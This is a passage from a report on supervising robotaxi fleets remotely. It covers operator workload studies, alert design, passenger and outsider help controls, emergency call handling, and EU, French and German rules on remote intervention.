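In *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) found that people understood driving scenes less well when they saw a rear-view feed as well as the front one. But an operator who is about to stop a car needs to know what is behind it. The rear view could appear only when the operator reaches for the stop command. Mutzenich also found that people watching 360-degree video made a simple choice faster and more accurately with a headset than with a screen.

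Touch may be another way to direct attention. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants monitored simulated ground and aerial vehicles for hazards. The hazards could appear in eight positions around the ground vehicle, or 14 positions at three heights around the aircraft. Participants received visual cues, vibrations from a wearable device, or both, and then rated their awareness and workload. A vibration can point only to a hazard that a sensor or program has already found, so it could at best speed up the response to an alert and would not expose a missed request.

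### How many vehicles one person can follow

Estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise have ranged from two to 12. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, attribute much of the disagreement to studies that mixed watching with helping. They tested watching alone at Coventry University, where 24 participants monitored three to nine simulated vehicles in a suburban setting modelled on Coventry. When a vehicle seemed to need help, participants passed it to a separate operator.

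Situation awareness was best with five vehicles, and monitoring was best with five to seven. With only three, participants tended to micro-manage and handed over vehicles that did not need it. The paper reports that people could cope with a temporary surge to nine without a significant loss of performance, but the university's summary, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), describes a considerable drop at nine. Both could be true if the drop was visible but not statistically significant with only 24 participants, though nine is a poor number to plan for either way.

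Participants took 13 seconds on average to respond, according to Coventry University. The delay was tolerable because the vehicles had stopped. A car moving at 30 mph would cover about 175 metres in that time.

The result is far below what some companies hope for. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (Bogg, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) notes that some commercial models have one operator supervising more than 30 vehicles. That may be feasible if "supervising" means answering requests, but the Coventry results do not support it if the operator has to notice what the vehicles miss. At five vehicles per person, Waymo's February 2026 fleet would have needed 600 people on duty instead of 70.

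One person can supervise many more vehicles in other tasks. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports research in which one person supervised more than 100 ground and aerial robots without an undue workload. A supervisor can direct a swarm as a group without following each robot, but a taxi that nobody is watching can hurt someone.

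The Coventry figure may be optimistic for a real control centre. Each trial lasted only 15 minutes, which is about how long the main decline in vigilance takes. Situations designed to prompt an intervention came about once every ten minutes per vehicle, so an operator watching five vehicles faced one about every two minutes and had little time to get bored.

### An alert that made people intervene less

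*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) also tested, in the same experiment, whether a visual alert would help people notice vehicles in trouble. Without the alert, people intervened more often, whether or not the vehicle needed help. Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more of the vehicles in trouble.

Participants sat in front of a 50-inch screen divided into equal windows, one per vehicle. They completed four 15-minute trials, with three, five, seven and nine vehicles. Each window showed video from the front of the vehicle, a text message giving its reason for stopping, and a timer that counted how long it had been stationary. A coloured border showed how likely the vehicle was to need help:

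| Border | What participants learned that it meant |
| --- | --- |
| Green | The vehicle has not stopped |
| Amber | It has stopped, probably temporarily, for example at traffic lights |
| Red | It has stopped, possibly permanently, and cannot determine whether it will be able to move |

The border turned amber after a vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds. Vehicles stopped often, for about 20 seconds on average, and most stops needed no action. Others, which Bogg and Birrell call "call dilemmas", lasted 51 seconds on average. In these, the vehicle requested help, did not move after the lights changed or the traffic ahead moved off, was boxed in at a junction, or stopped for no stated reason.

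To test the alert, the researchers kept one vehicle's border unchanged throughout its final halt in each trial. Half of these halts were call dilemmas and half were harmless. Participants intervened more often without the alert in both the call dilemmas (*p* = .004) and the harmless halts (*p* = .002), so the alert reduced needed interventions as well as unneeded ones.

Bogg and Birrell explain this by a bias towards action and by the tension people feel when something remains unfinished. An amber border relieved the tension because the vehicle appeared to be aware of its situation. A simpler explanation is that participants called for help because the display seemed faulty. They had learned that green meant "not stopped" and amber meant "probably temporary", so a border that stayed green contradicted the timer and the video, which showed a stationary car. The experiment cannot separate the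 two explanations. It also gave each person only four altered halts, always at the end of a vehicle's run, and an unneeded call had no consequences for the participants.

The pattern of unneeded interventions is more directly useful to a designer:

| Harmless reason for the halt | Share of unneeded interventions | Average length of halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passenger getting in or out | 53.7% | 45 seconds |
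| Traffic lights | 22.4% | 21 seconds |
| Congestion | 17.4% | 22 seconds |
| Pedestrians in the road | 6.4% | 12 seconds |

The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (correlation 0.83). Passenger stops lasted longest, and participants could not tell whether a stop was going well. Some suggested adding cabin video or progress messages. Even a short update, such as "passenger boarding, door open", might prevent many of these interventions.

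The vehicle's message had the strongest effect. Participants helped 92% of the time when a vehicle requested help, and did not intervene 94% of the time when it made no request. This works well when the vehicle correctly judges whether it needs help. But a proactive operator is meant to catch vehicles that need help and do not request it, and a person who follows the vehicle's message this closely adds little protection.

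Bogg and Birrell recommend that the vehicle send a reassuring message when it is performing as expected and no message when it is unsure. Silence would prompt the operator to look, which is also the right response if the message system fails. However, a car that has confidently misread a road closure would also send the reassuring message. A safer design would base some of the reassurance on evidence from outside the vehicle, such as a check that the road is open. The experiment did not test such cases because all its events involved stationary vehicles. Operators also need to catch cars that are moving where they should not be.

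### What an operator can safely do with a partial view

An operator who notices something has several possible responses, and they require very different amounts of knowledge about the scene.

| Action | What the operator needs to know | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold a parked vehicle | That it is standing somewhere safe | Delay |
| Reroute a vehicle | Where the hazard is, and that the other road is open | A longer trip, or a second hazard |
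| Restrict the fleet's area | Roughly where and when the hazard applies | Lost trips, and vehicles already inside the area |
| Order a minimal risk manoeuvre | Whether the ADS can still find a good place to stop | A blocked lane, or a poor stopping place |
| Order an immediate stop | What is behind and around the vehicle | A rear-end collision |
| Advise the ADS | The object or path in question and what surrounds it | The vehicle acts on a false belief |
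| Drive | The whole scene, continuously | Any collision a driver could cause |

The first three actions are the best suited to an operator who has a map but no video. They work before the vehicle reaches the hazard, and the ADS continues to handle the surrounding traffic. A mistake usually causes only a delay. It can be more serious if the vehicle is already inside a restricted area, because the operator then has to choose between letting it finish, turning it round and stopping it. If a flood is rising, stopping it there may be the worst choice.

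A minimal risk manoeuvre is easy to confuse with an emergency stop. In the manoeuvre, the ADS chooses where and how to stop, so the operator does not need to judge the gap to the car behind. This works if the fault is outside the ADS, such as a door that will not close. It works less well if the operator is intervening because the ADS has misread the road, since the same software will choose the stopping place. Wolf and colleagues assume that the manoeuvre is always safe, and accept that if it were not, the operator would need an emergency stop to override the ADS. An emergency stop button should be separate from the ordinary stop command and harder to press by accident.

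To advise a vehicle or drive it remotely, an operator needs a current view of the scene and enough time to understand it. An operator who has just spotted trouble while scanning ten vehicles has neither, and should usually reroute or slow the vehicle first, if the system allows it, then use the time gained to study the scene or bring in a colleague.

### The cost of stopping a vehicle that was coping

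An operator can also stop a vehicle that would have managed without help. In the Coventry experiment, an unneeded intervention meant passing a stationary car to another person, so it mainly took up that person's time. On the road, the car may also remain stopped while the second operator works out why it stopped, even if the traffic ahead clears.

Stopping a moving vehicle causes more trouble for other people. Suppose a street carries ten cars a minute in a single lane, and 30 a minute can pass once a blockage clears. If a driverless car blocks the lane for two minutes, 20 cars queue behind it and the queue takes another minute to clear, for a total delay of 30 car-minutes. If it blocks the lane for ten minutes, the queue reaches 100 cars and takes five minutes to clear, and the total delay is 750 car-minutes, 25 times as much for a stop five times as long. A queue of 100 cars is also about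 700 metres long, enough to block the junctions behind it and hold up an ambulance.

A mistaken stop does much less harm if someone reverses it quickly. The operator who ordered the stop should stay with the vehicle until it moves again, rather than return to scanning and leave it in a queue for someone else.

An operator should sometimes stop the vehicle even when the stop will probably turn out to be unneeded. The threshold rule for the vehicle's own requests applies here too, with the cost of stopping in place of the cost of asking. If an unneeded stop costs $50 and the trouble it might prevent would cost $10,000, the operator should act once the chance of trouble passes 0.5%. If the chance is 1%, stopping is right even though 99 stops in 100 would turn out to be unneeded. If a company disciplines operators for every unneeded stop, they will learn to wait too long.

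Nobody can estimate a 0.5% chance from a few seconds of video, so the company should make these decisions in advance. It could list the situations that justify an immediate order, such as a car heading between cones into a work zone, and those the operator should watch first, such as a long stop with a passenger at the door.

### Watching a vehicle sent beyond its ODD

An operator's instructions may also make monitoring necessary. Inside the ODD, an assistant can approve a manoeuvre and choose whether to watch, because the ADS can still avoid collisions. Shi and colleagues consider continuous monitoring mandatory once the assistant directs the vehicle beyond its ODD. They present this as a consequence of how the system works, not as a general legal requirement.

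They reason that the assistant's advice can disable one of the vehicle's own safeguards. An ADS that has stopped for an object may disregard it once an assistant marks the area as drivable, even though detecting the object was what would have kept the car from hitting it. That check might also have caught a mistake, or a person stepping into the same area a moment later, so an assistant who overrules it has to watch the area instead.

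Wolf and colleagues also require monitoring when an operator temporarily widens the ODD, for instance by letting a vehicle cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry.

Watching helps only if the operator can stop the vehicle in time. Suppose the operator needs two seconds to react, and the video and the stop command together take another half second to cross the network. The vehicle travels 2.2 metres at 2 mph, 5.6 metres at 5 mph and 17 metres at 15 mph before the brakes come on. Permission to leave the ODD should therefore come with a low speed limit. The vehicle could also be set to move only while the operator holds down a button, and to stop if the operator lets go or the link fails. This safeguard still requires a vehicle that can stop safely outside the ODD without help, as Brettin and colleagues argued.

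This duty takes up staff time. If an operator needs 30 seconds to answer a request, and the vehicle then takes 45 seconds to cover 100 metres at 5 mph, the session lasts 75 seconds. During that time, the operator cannot watch or help another vehicle. A staffing plan based only on how fast operators answer will provide too few of them for a service that often sends its vehicles past their limits.

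The company also needs to define when the duty ends. The ADS may not detect that it is still outside its ODD, so the operator should confirm on the map and the video that the vehicle is back on a road it can handle. Waymo has given its agents more ability to help cars that have strayed into freeway roadworks. The check matters there because software that failed to detect the start of a work zone may also fail to detect its end.

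## Letting passengers and people nearby call for help

A passenger is in the vehicle for the whole ride, while an operator monitoring a fleet sees it only occasionally, so the passenger can notice trouble that everyone else misses. This helps only when someone is aboard. The Waymo car that passed the school bus in Austin and the one that drove into the San Antonio flood were both empty. A passenger who notices a problem still has to reach a person who can act on it.

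### What each control sets in motion

A help control can open a conversation, request that the ADS stop the vehicle, or bring in someone who can influence the driving. Its label does not always make clear which of these will happen.

Waymo riders can tap a Support button on the in-car screen or call through the app, according to Waymo's *Contact Support*. Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* says they can also use the app to change the destination, pull the car over or cancel the trip. Android Authority's *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* (2026) reported in August that riders in Waymo's Ojai vehicles can ask Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to pull over.

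Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) describes a touchscreen beside each seat, an Emergency Call Button above each row, an app and a phone number. All of them connect to Zoox Support, and the emergency button does not call 911. A rider who wants to get out can press "Pull Over". Support then speaks to the rider to confirm the request, and the vehicle pulls over when it is safe. The confirmation stops an accidental press from ending the ride, but a vehicle moving at 30 mph travels about 270 metres during a 20-second exchange. Zoox does not explain what happens if the rider cannot reply, for example because they are choking. Treating silence after a press as confirmation would be safer.

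Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describes a Stop button between the ceiling lights that ends the ride and connects the rider to support. Like the "Pull Over" button on the screen, it requests a stop at the side of the road. To stop the car in its lane, a rider has to pull the door lever all the way up, which also releases the door. Tesla reserves this for imminent danger or when the car does not respond to a request to pull over, and warns that misuse could kill someone. At highway speed, pulling the lever might only make the car start to pull over.

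Combining an emergency stop with a door release is awkward because a frightened rider may end up beside an open door in traffic. Tesla's earlier arrangement was more cautious, with a "Stop in Lane" control available to the employee riding as a safety monitor but not to riders, according to Not Tesla App's *First Look at Tesla's Robotaxi App and Its Features*.

| Control | What it starts | Who chooses the stopping place |
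| --- | --- | --- |
| Support or Help | A conversation | Nobody, unless the call leads to a stop |
| Pull Over (Waymo, Tesla) | A stop at the roadside | ADS |
| Pull Over (Zoox) | A call to confirm, then a stop | ADS |
| Stop button (Cybercab) | A stop at the roadside and a call | ADS |
| Door lever pulled fully up (Cybercab) | A stop in the lane and an open door | The rider's timing largely decides it |

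A pull-over request depends on the software that may have caused the problem. The Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH* described a ride in Dallas in April 2026. According to the rider's post, the car missed its exit, continued along the highway and then tried to pull over while traffic passed at 80 to 90 mph. A Tesla support agent came on to help, but the connection broke within seconds.

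If a call drops, a support agent should immediately call the rider's phone. Waymo trains its agents to do this when they cannot connect through the car.

### What passengers notice and what they cannot judge

A passenger may notice some hazards, such as smoke, before the vehicle does. According to NHTSA (2026), Zoox recalled the software on 105 robotaxis in July 2026 because the vehicles might fail to detect heavy smoke and drive into it, particularly at active emergency scenes.

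Passengers also know when they feel ill, when somebody outside is threatening them, and when the car keeps passing the same places. They may feel a bump that the sensors have not classified as a collision. Zoox asks riders to report unexpected driving, close calls, contact with any object, unplanned stops and feeling sick.

Passengers are much worse at judging what the vehicle should do next. They cannot tell whether the ADS has already detected a hazard. Hard braking that seems pointless to them may be for a cyclist they cannot see. They also have a poor view of traffic coming up behind. In a Zoox robotaxi, two of the four seats face backwards, so the people in them see little of the road ahead.

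Calls about driving will include many false alarms. Suppose a service gives 400,000 rides a week and the automated driving system misses something serious in one of every 10,000, or 40 rides. Riders call to report 12 of these. They also call about the driving in one of every 500 ordinary rides, which adds about 800 calls. Only 12 of the 812 calls, or 1.5%, concern a serious problem.

If it costs $2 for an operator to look at the road after each call, the company pays about $1,600 a week, or $135 for each real problem found. Stopping the car after every call, at $50 a stop, would cost about $40,600 a week, or $3,400 for each real problem. Stopping every time could still be worthwhile if a missed problem costs $10,000, but looking first is far cheaper. When a rider calls about the car's driving, an operator should check the vehicle's cameras immediately, and the operator should usually decide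 whether to order a stop.

Passengers' calls are also slow. A rider may need 10 seconds to decide that something is wrong, 5 to find the button, and 15 to get through and explain the problem. A car at 65 mph covers about 870 metres in those 30 seconds. Calls can help with a car that keeps circling a block or heads towards smoke in the distance, but they come too late for a car about to run a red light.

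### Sorting the calls

A control centre has to sort calls by the kind of help the rider needs, because a response that suits one rider may endanger another.

| Kind of call | Who should deal with it | Should the vehicle stop? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort, such as a dirty seat | Customer support | No |
| Medical | Emergency services, with an agent staying on the line | Usually, where an ambulance can reach it |
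| Security, with the threat outside | Police, and an operator who can help the car leave | Usually not |
| Driving | An operator who can see the road and influence the vehicle | Only if slowing or rerouting is not enough |

Comfort calls are the easiest to handle. They can wait, and should not delay a call about something urgent such as chest pain. TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* (July 2026) describes one from Sarah Vasile, a frequent Waymo rider in Los Angeles, who realised just before a ride that she had stepped in dog mess. She pressed the call button to report it, and Waymo's staff told her that the car would return to its depot after her trip.

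If a passenger has a medical emergency and the hospital is two minutes away, driving on may be better than waiting for an ambulance at the roadside. A customer agent should not have to make that decision alone, so the call needs to include an emergency dispatcher. In December 2025, a woman gave birth in a Waymo on her way to a San Francisco hospital. A remote assistant called the rider after the vehicle detected "unusual activity", then contacted 911.

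Tesla tells riders to call 911 in an emergency before contacting support. This is sensible, but if the rider calls from their own phone and does nothing else, the car may keep driving while the ambulance heads for the place where the call began. Waymo's app has a 911 button that also sends Support an urgent notification, so that an agent can call into the car.

When passengers call for help during an attack, a stopped car can add to the danger. San Francisco Download's *What Happens When Your Waymo Gets Attacked?* (2026) described a January incident in which a man punched the windows of a Waymo and shouted at Doug Fulop and two companions inside. Support told them to stay put. After six minutes, the attacker stepped back far enough for the car to detect a clear path, and it drove away.

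Fulop reached a person quickly enough to get instructions, but that person did not move the car. The ADS should not drive at someone standing in front of it, but an operator could check whether the car has room to reverse and suggest that path. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* points out that nearly all the tools riders have are indirect. For example, changing the destination does nothing while somebody is blocking the way.

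### How a call about driving gets lost

A rider who reports bad driving may reach someone who cannot influence it. The French Ministry for Transportation separates acting on the vehicle from dealing with its users, and companies often divide their staff the same way. If the two groups cannot pass calls to each other, the rider's warning is only noted in a customer record.

The risk is clearest at Motional, whose vehicle-assistance agents have no access to the cabin. A rider who wants to warn that the car is heading into a closed lane must reach someone else, who then has to find the right agent, identify the vehicle and repeat the warning. This protects riders' privacy, but the two teams must be able to relay warnings quickly.

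Tesla connects riders directly to its remote operators. According to its letter to Senator Markey, operators can talk to a rider who asks for help, but when the ADS requests help, they can also advise the vehicle and change its path. Tesla may well let operators do this after a rider's call too, but the letter does not say so.

According to Waymo's letter, the company's Event Response Team deals with riders and police during incidents. Neither the letter nor the *Contact Support* page explains how a rider's complaint about driving reaches someone who can advise the car. Zoox Support can request a pull-over, so a rider who sees a closed lane ahead can get the vehicle stopped, though perhaps not redirected.

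EU approval rules require that passengers can call the remote operator if the vehicle's safety concept includes one. *In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center*, from Volkswagen's ride-sharing company MOIA, describes a support button and a red SOS/Stop button above the seat, both of which connect to the fleet control centre. Staff can tell from the button how urgent the call is, and the rider does not have to know which department to ask for. MOIA, whose test vehicles still carry safety drivers, may exclude riders who misuse the buttons, which will discourage pranks but perhaps also nervous riders who are unsure whether a problem is serious enough.

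Safety reports can also get lost when riders send them through a slow channel. Electrek (2025) reported that a Tesla rider saw the safety driver asleep during a trip. The rider told the support team through the app, said there were videos, and had received no reply more than a week later. The report was urgent because safety drivers are there to catch the software's mistakes. Anyone who reads app messages or answers live calls should be able to pass such a report to the safety team at once.

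For live calls, the simplest arrangement is a three-way conversation. The customer agent stays on the line with the rider and, at the first mention of driving, brings in an operator whose screen opens on that vehicle's cameras and map. The operator can then question the rider directly instead of relying on a secondhand description of the road. Customer agents need training for this even if they never control the vehicle. The French Ministry for Transportation accepts that some tasks outside remote intervention still affect safety, and requires the people who do them to be authorised under the operator's safety management system.

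### Passengers who cannot ask or do not answer

Some of the people who most need help will never press a button to request it. A company can find them only by watching for signs of trouble and contacting them first, and it then has to decide what it means if they don't reply.

The most common case is a rider who has fallen asleep. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) describes Ditto Kasendar, who dozed off in a Waymo on his way home in Los Angeles. A remote assistant repeatedly tried to wake him through the speakers before calling 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended.

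Austin recorded 99 such "sleeper" calls in Waymo's first nine months there. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 in 2025, according to TTNews. Digital Trends reported that earlier, when robotaxis were still on trial in San Francisco, Cruise staff called 911 three times within a couple of months for riders who turned out to be asleep.

In these cases, the remote assistant's failed attempt to talk to the rider triggers the 911 call, rather than a request from the rider or the ADS. Company rules often require the call. Dispatchers then have to assume the worst. In Austin, they treat the call as a possible heart attack if the assistant cannot tell whether the rider is breathing.

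Roger Patterson, a commander with the local emergency medical service, estimated that about 3% of riders need to go to hospital. At that rate, emergency crews go out about 33 times for each rider they take to hospital. That could still be worthwhile, because one of those riders may be dying. But the response in Kasendar's case was slow to start, although a rider whose heart has stopped needs help within minutes. It was also a heavy response for a rider who might only be asleep and not need a fire crew.

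Better information from the cabin would improve both outcomes. If an assistant could see that a rider was breathing normally, they could spend longer trying to wake the rider with louder sound, brighter lights and a phone call, and then send a company employee to knock on the window. If the rider was not breathing, or the assistant could not tell, the assistant should call 911 within a minute or two. Some ordinary cars already use radar to detect the breathing of children left on the back seat, and the same kind of sensor could help assistants check on a rider.

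The company has little financial reason to make these improvements, because the city pays most of the cost of each 911 call. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told the reporters that local governments are "massively subsidizing" automated driving. Charging the company whenever the rider turned out to be asleep would give it a reason to improve, but might also make it hesitate to call 911 for a rider who was seriously ill. It would be safer to charge only for calls made without first checking the cabin camera.

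A passenger's silence should get a faster response after a crash than at the end of a quiet ride home, because the crash is already strong evidence that someone could be hurt. Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* explains that when a car detects a collision, it stops in its lane, turns on its hazard lights and opens a call to the cabin. If nobody answers, Tesla calls 911.

Children and disabled riders may be awake and willing to call but unable to use the controls. Tesla does not allow anyone under 13 in a Cybercab. Zoox accepts children who ride with an adult, which leaves open what a six-year-old should do if the adult collapses. A child strapped into a booster seat may not be able to reach a button on the ceiling or read the touchscreen.

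A blind rider may not know where the button is. In a review on AppleVis, a website for blind users of Apple products, one user found that few buttons in Zoox's app had clear labels, and wanted voice commands and spoken descriptions of where the vehicle's controls are. A service that replies only by voice is difficult for deaf riders. Waymo's *Accessibility features* describes support by call or text, which suits both groups better than a voice link alone. An emergency control should work by touch, and the reply should come as both speech and text.

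Monitoring the cabin for passengers who cannot call for help also intrudes on the privacy of other passengers. Neuman (2026), in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, reported that Waymo disabled a car and alerted police because two 15-year-olds inside were alledgedly drinking alcohol and firing toy guns from it. Toy guns pointed out of a car can frighten people and provoke a dangerous response, so the company had a reason to act. But riders may avoid calling for help if they expect the call to bring the police. A company should tell riders when staff can see and hear them, and what behaviour it will report.

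### What riders made of the help they received

Riders' accounts suggest that they value a human voice and judge the service by whether the person can do anything. Kasendar told the reporters that the response to his nap made him more likely to use Waymo, which he already rode four or five times a week. "It feels safer in a way," he said. It also helped that he paid only the original $8 fare. Vasile was glad that the next passenger would not get a dirty car.

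Both of them needed something that Waymo could provide without changing how the car drove. Fulop's group needed the car to leave, but was advised to wait and so stayed inside it for six minutes. These few news stories cannot represent millions of riders, because reporters seldom cover people who pressed the button and got an ordinary answer.

Robotaxi companies do not publish statistics on sleeping riders or emergencies during rides. They could answer much of the question from their call logs by measuring how many riders call per 10,000 trips, how long they wait, how many calls concern driving, and how many of those reach an operator who can influence the vehicle. They would also need to survey riders who noticed a problem but did not call, because the logs do not include them.

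### Reaching an operator from outside the vehicle

Police officers, firefighters and other road users may notice a problem that people inside the vehicle cannot see, or one that arises when it is empty. They first need to find out whom to call. Zoox prints a phone number on both ends of its robotaxi, and people can also speak to its staff by standing near the doors, according to Zoox (2025). Its remote operators can play recorded messages outside the vehicle, including one that explains how to open the doors in an emergency.

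Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* reported that emergency crews have to call Tesla support and show a badge to unlock the driving controls on the Cybercab's touchscreen. The badge check keeps a thief from driving the car away, but it takes time and needs a working connection.

Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief in Chandler, Arizona, told reporters that companies should agree on one way to immobilise a vehicle, open its doors and contact remote staff, according to TTNews. His crews have about four minutes on the way to a call, too little time to look up a robotaxi's make and instructions. Training helps only if crews can remember it, and each new company adds another procedure to remember.

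On 1 March 2026, a Waymo picking up a passenger near a mass shooting in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene, as Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reported. An ambulance crew in that situation needs a hotline that somebody answers immediately and an operator who can tell which of the company's cars is in the way. The dispatcher who waited 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco power outage had neither of these.

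Ordinary road users have fewer options. A person hit by a Tesla robotaxi can file a claim form. Waymo's *How can we help you?* offers a phone number for urgent matters and a collision form that witnesses can also use. Forms are useful after a crash, but they cannot help a road worker who sees a robotaxi turning between the cones. That worker needs a short phone number on the side of the car and a vehicle number large enough to read from a distance.

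A public number would also attract pranks, and a stranger should not be able to stop a car on a freeway by telephone. The company can handle this the way it handles riders' false alarms, by having an operator check the vehicle's cameras after each call and then decide what to do. A verified call from police or firefighters should carry more weight, since they may know about a danger that the cameras do not show, such as a gas leak.

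## What the law requires of each initiator

A company may leave out a call button, a cabin camera or an emergency hotline unless the law requires one. For each set of rules, a designer can check whether the vehicle must be able to request help, whether an operator may or must act without a request, whether a passenger must be able to call, and what the vehicle does in the meantime.

EU law governs how manufacturers build driverless vehicles, while member states regulate how companies operate them on the road.

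### When an EU-approved vehicle must stop and warn

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the requirements for type-approval, the official confirmation that a vehicle design meets EU rules. It applies to vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and to automated parking. A manufacturer does not have to provide a remote operator, and most duties concerning one apply only if the manufacturer's safety concept (its description of the measures that keep the vehicle safe) includes one.

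The ADS must recognise the limits of its ODD, anticipate leaving it and detect when a condition no longer holds. It must recognise conditions including rain, snow, fog, time of day and lane markings. When it reaches a limit, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and warn the remote operator, if there is one.

This is a duty to stop and to report the stop. The regulation does not require the vehicle to request help earlier, when an operator might still make the stop unnecessary, although an ADS that predicts it will reach its limits could do so. The vehicle should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, unless it has a severe failure, and must stop in the safest possible place. Braking at that rate from 50 km/h (31 mph) takes about 24 metres. This spares the driver behind the hardest braking, but the stop can still surprise them.

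The ADS must also report a major failure to the operator and the passengers immediately after detecting it, so a failure it does not detect triggers no report.

The required documentation may be more useful to a safety engineer than the duty to warn. The manufacturer has to list the types of situation in which the ADS will request support, explain how the ADS sends the request, and describe the procedure if the request fails. Approval authorities must then check critical scenarios, and the regulation's examples include a lost connection and an absent operator. An auditor can compare the manufacturer's list with the vehicle's behaviour, though the list can cover only situations the manufacturer foresaw.

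### What an operator may do under the EU rules

The regulation lists what a remote operator may do, provided it is safe. Some of these powers apply only while the vehicle is standing still:

| Action by the remote operator | Must the vehicle be at a standstill first? |
| --- | --- |
| Request a minimal risk manoeuvre | No |
| Change the route or the stops | No |
| Confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes | Yes |
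| After a minimal risk manoeuvre, have the ADS move the vehicle to a better place at up to 6 km/h | Yes |

An operator can confirm a manoeuvre only after the vehicle has proposed one. The other three powers do not depend on a request from the vehicle, so an operator who learns of a flood ahead may reroute a car or order it to stop. But the regulation's performance requirements do not oblige operators to watch a vehicle or to intervene when they see trouble.

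The standstill condition excludes some American practices. Waymo's cars can use an agent's advice while moving, but an EU-approved vehicle would have to stop before an operator could confirm its plan. The EU also bars remote intervention operators from driving the vehicle, while Tesla lets its operators drive a badly placed car at up to 10 mph.

The rules also make it difficult to guide a vehicle past an obstacle that lies outside its ODD. A vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks, the operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. If a car stops at the entrance to unmapped roadworks, then on a strict reading it has to wait until the cones have been removed, or crawl to a better place nearby at 6 km/h, which takes a minute per 100 metres. A manufacturer might argue that an operator's approval removes the cause, but should settle this with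 the approval authority before relying on it.

### Passengers and records under the EU rules

If the safety concept includes a remote operator, the vehicle must have a clearly marked audiovisual link through which passengers can call that operator. Passengers must also be able to request a minimal risk manoeuvre, whether or not there is an operator. They can therefore ask the vehicle to stop without first convincing an operator.

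The operator must have a camera view of the cabin and the vehicle's surroundings, and must be able to open powered doors remotely. These rules would make it hard to reproduce Motional's arrangement, in which the agents who advise the vehicle cannot see or hear the cabin. However, the regulation allows several people to share the operator's role, so a company could still divide the work.

The ADS must record every request it sends to the operator and every request or input the operator sends back, with the position and a time accurate to one second. An investigator could recognise an unanswered request because no input follows it. The European Commission recommends storage for 2,500 time-stamped entries, which is meant to cover six months, or about 14 entries a day. A vehicle that sent ten requests a day and received ten answers would fill that storage in about four months, after which new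 entries would overwrite the oldest.

The list of events that the ADS must record does not include passengers' calls. If a rider warns of a closed lane and nobody acts, the required log may not include the warning. A company that wants to learn from such calls has to keep its own record of them and match it to the vehicle's log.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026 but left these duties unchanged. It added requirements for automated parking, including one for a vehicle that only appears to leave its ODD, for example because of a brief positioning error. Such a vehicle may continue its trip once it has confirmed that it is still inside the ODD. This is a sensible way to handle readings that fluctuate around a limit, but it applies only to parking.

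The amendment also began to lift the limit on vehicle numbers, but only for parking systems. Other driverless vehicles remained under a small-series scheme, which allows at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year across the EU, less than half the number of vehicles covered by Waymo's June 2026 recall.

### France: who may intervene

French law also restricts who may carry out a remote intervention. According to the French Ministry for Transportation, a 2021 ordinance requires that person to be authorised and to hold a driving licence for the category of vehicle. An August 2022 decree distinguishes operators, who carry out the interventions, from supervisors, who are responsible for verifying that operators follow the procedures. Koopman uses "supervisor" differently, to mean someone who watches the automation.

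The 2021 decree's definition lists the orders and approvals that count as remote intervention. It does not specify when an operator must give them or whether the vehicle must request them first.

The ministry's non-binding interpretation is that an act counts as remote intervention only if it affects the ADS. Watching a video feed or talking to a passenger would normally fall outside the definition. A company could therefore have someone without authority to intervene watch the fleet. If that person saw a car turn between cones, they would have to find an authorised colleague, and in ten seconds at 50 km/h the car would travel about 140 metres. It would be safer to authorise everyone the company expects to notice trouble.

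EU rules fill in the rest for vehicles with EU type-approval, including the warning at the ODD boundary and the passengers' call link.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires every autonomous vehicle in regular service to have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the vehicle's driving function and approve manoeuvres from outside.

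If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, section 1e of the Act requires it to stop in a minimal risk condition. It must then propose possible manoeuvres to the supervisor and send the data needed to judge them. The vehicle must also report impaired functions without delay and enter a minimal risk condition if its radio link fails.

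When the vehicle needs the supervisor to approve a manoeuvre or deactivate the driving function, it must signal this with enough time in reserve. The Act does not specify how much time is enough, so the manufacturer has to determine it, for instance by counting back from the last good stopping place.

Section 1f requires the supervisor to assess any proposed manoeuvre and approve it if the data allow a judgment and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. The supervisor must deactivate the driving function without delay once the vehicle signals that this is necessary. The supervisor must also evaluate the vehicle's signals about its condition and take any necessary safety measures.

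All these duties begin with a signal from the vehicle. A German supervisor may also stop a car without such a signal, because the definition in the Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/29875*, the committee version of the 2021 law, allows either the vehicle or the supervisor to bring about the minimal risk condition. But section 1f does not require the supervisor to look for reasons to do so, and section 1e requires the vehicle to be able to drive without the supervisor's permanent monitoring.

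Under Koopman's test, the German technical supervisor is therefore mostly a decider, despite the title. The duty to evaluate status signals involves a little supervision, like that of a fleet manager who reads data without watching the road. A supervisor who sees a danger and does nothing might still be responsible under ordinary negligence law.

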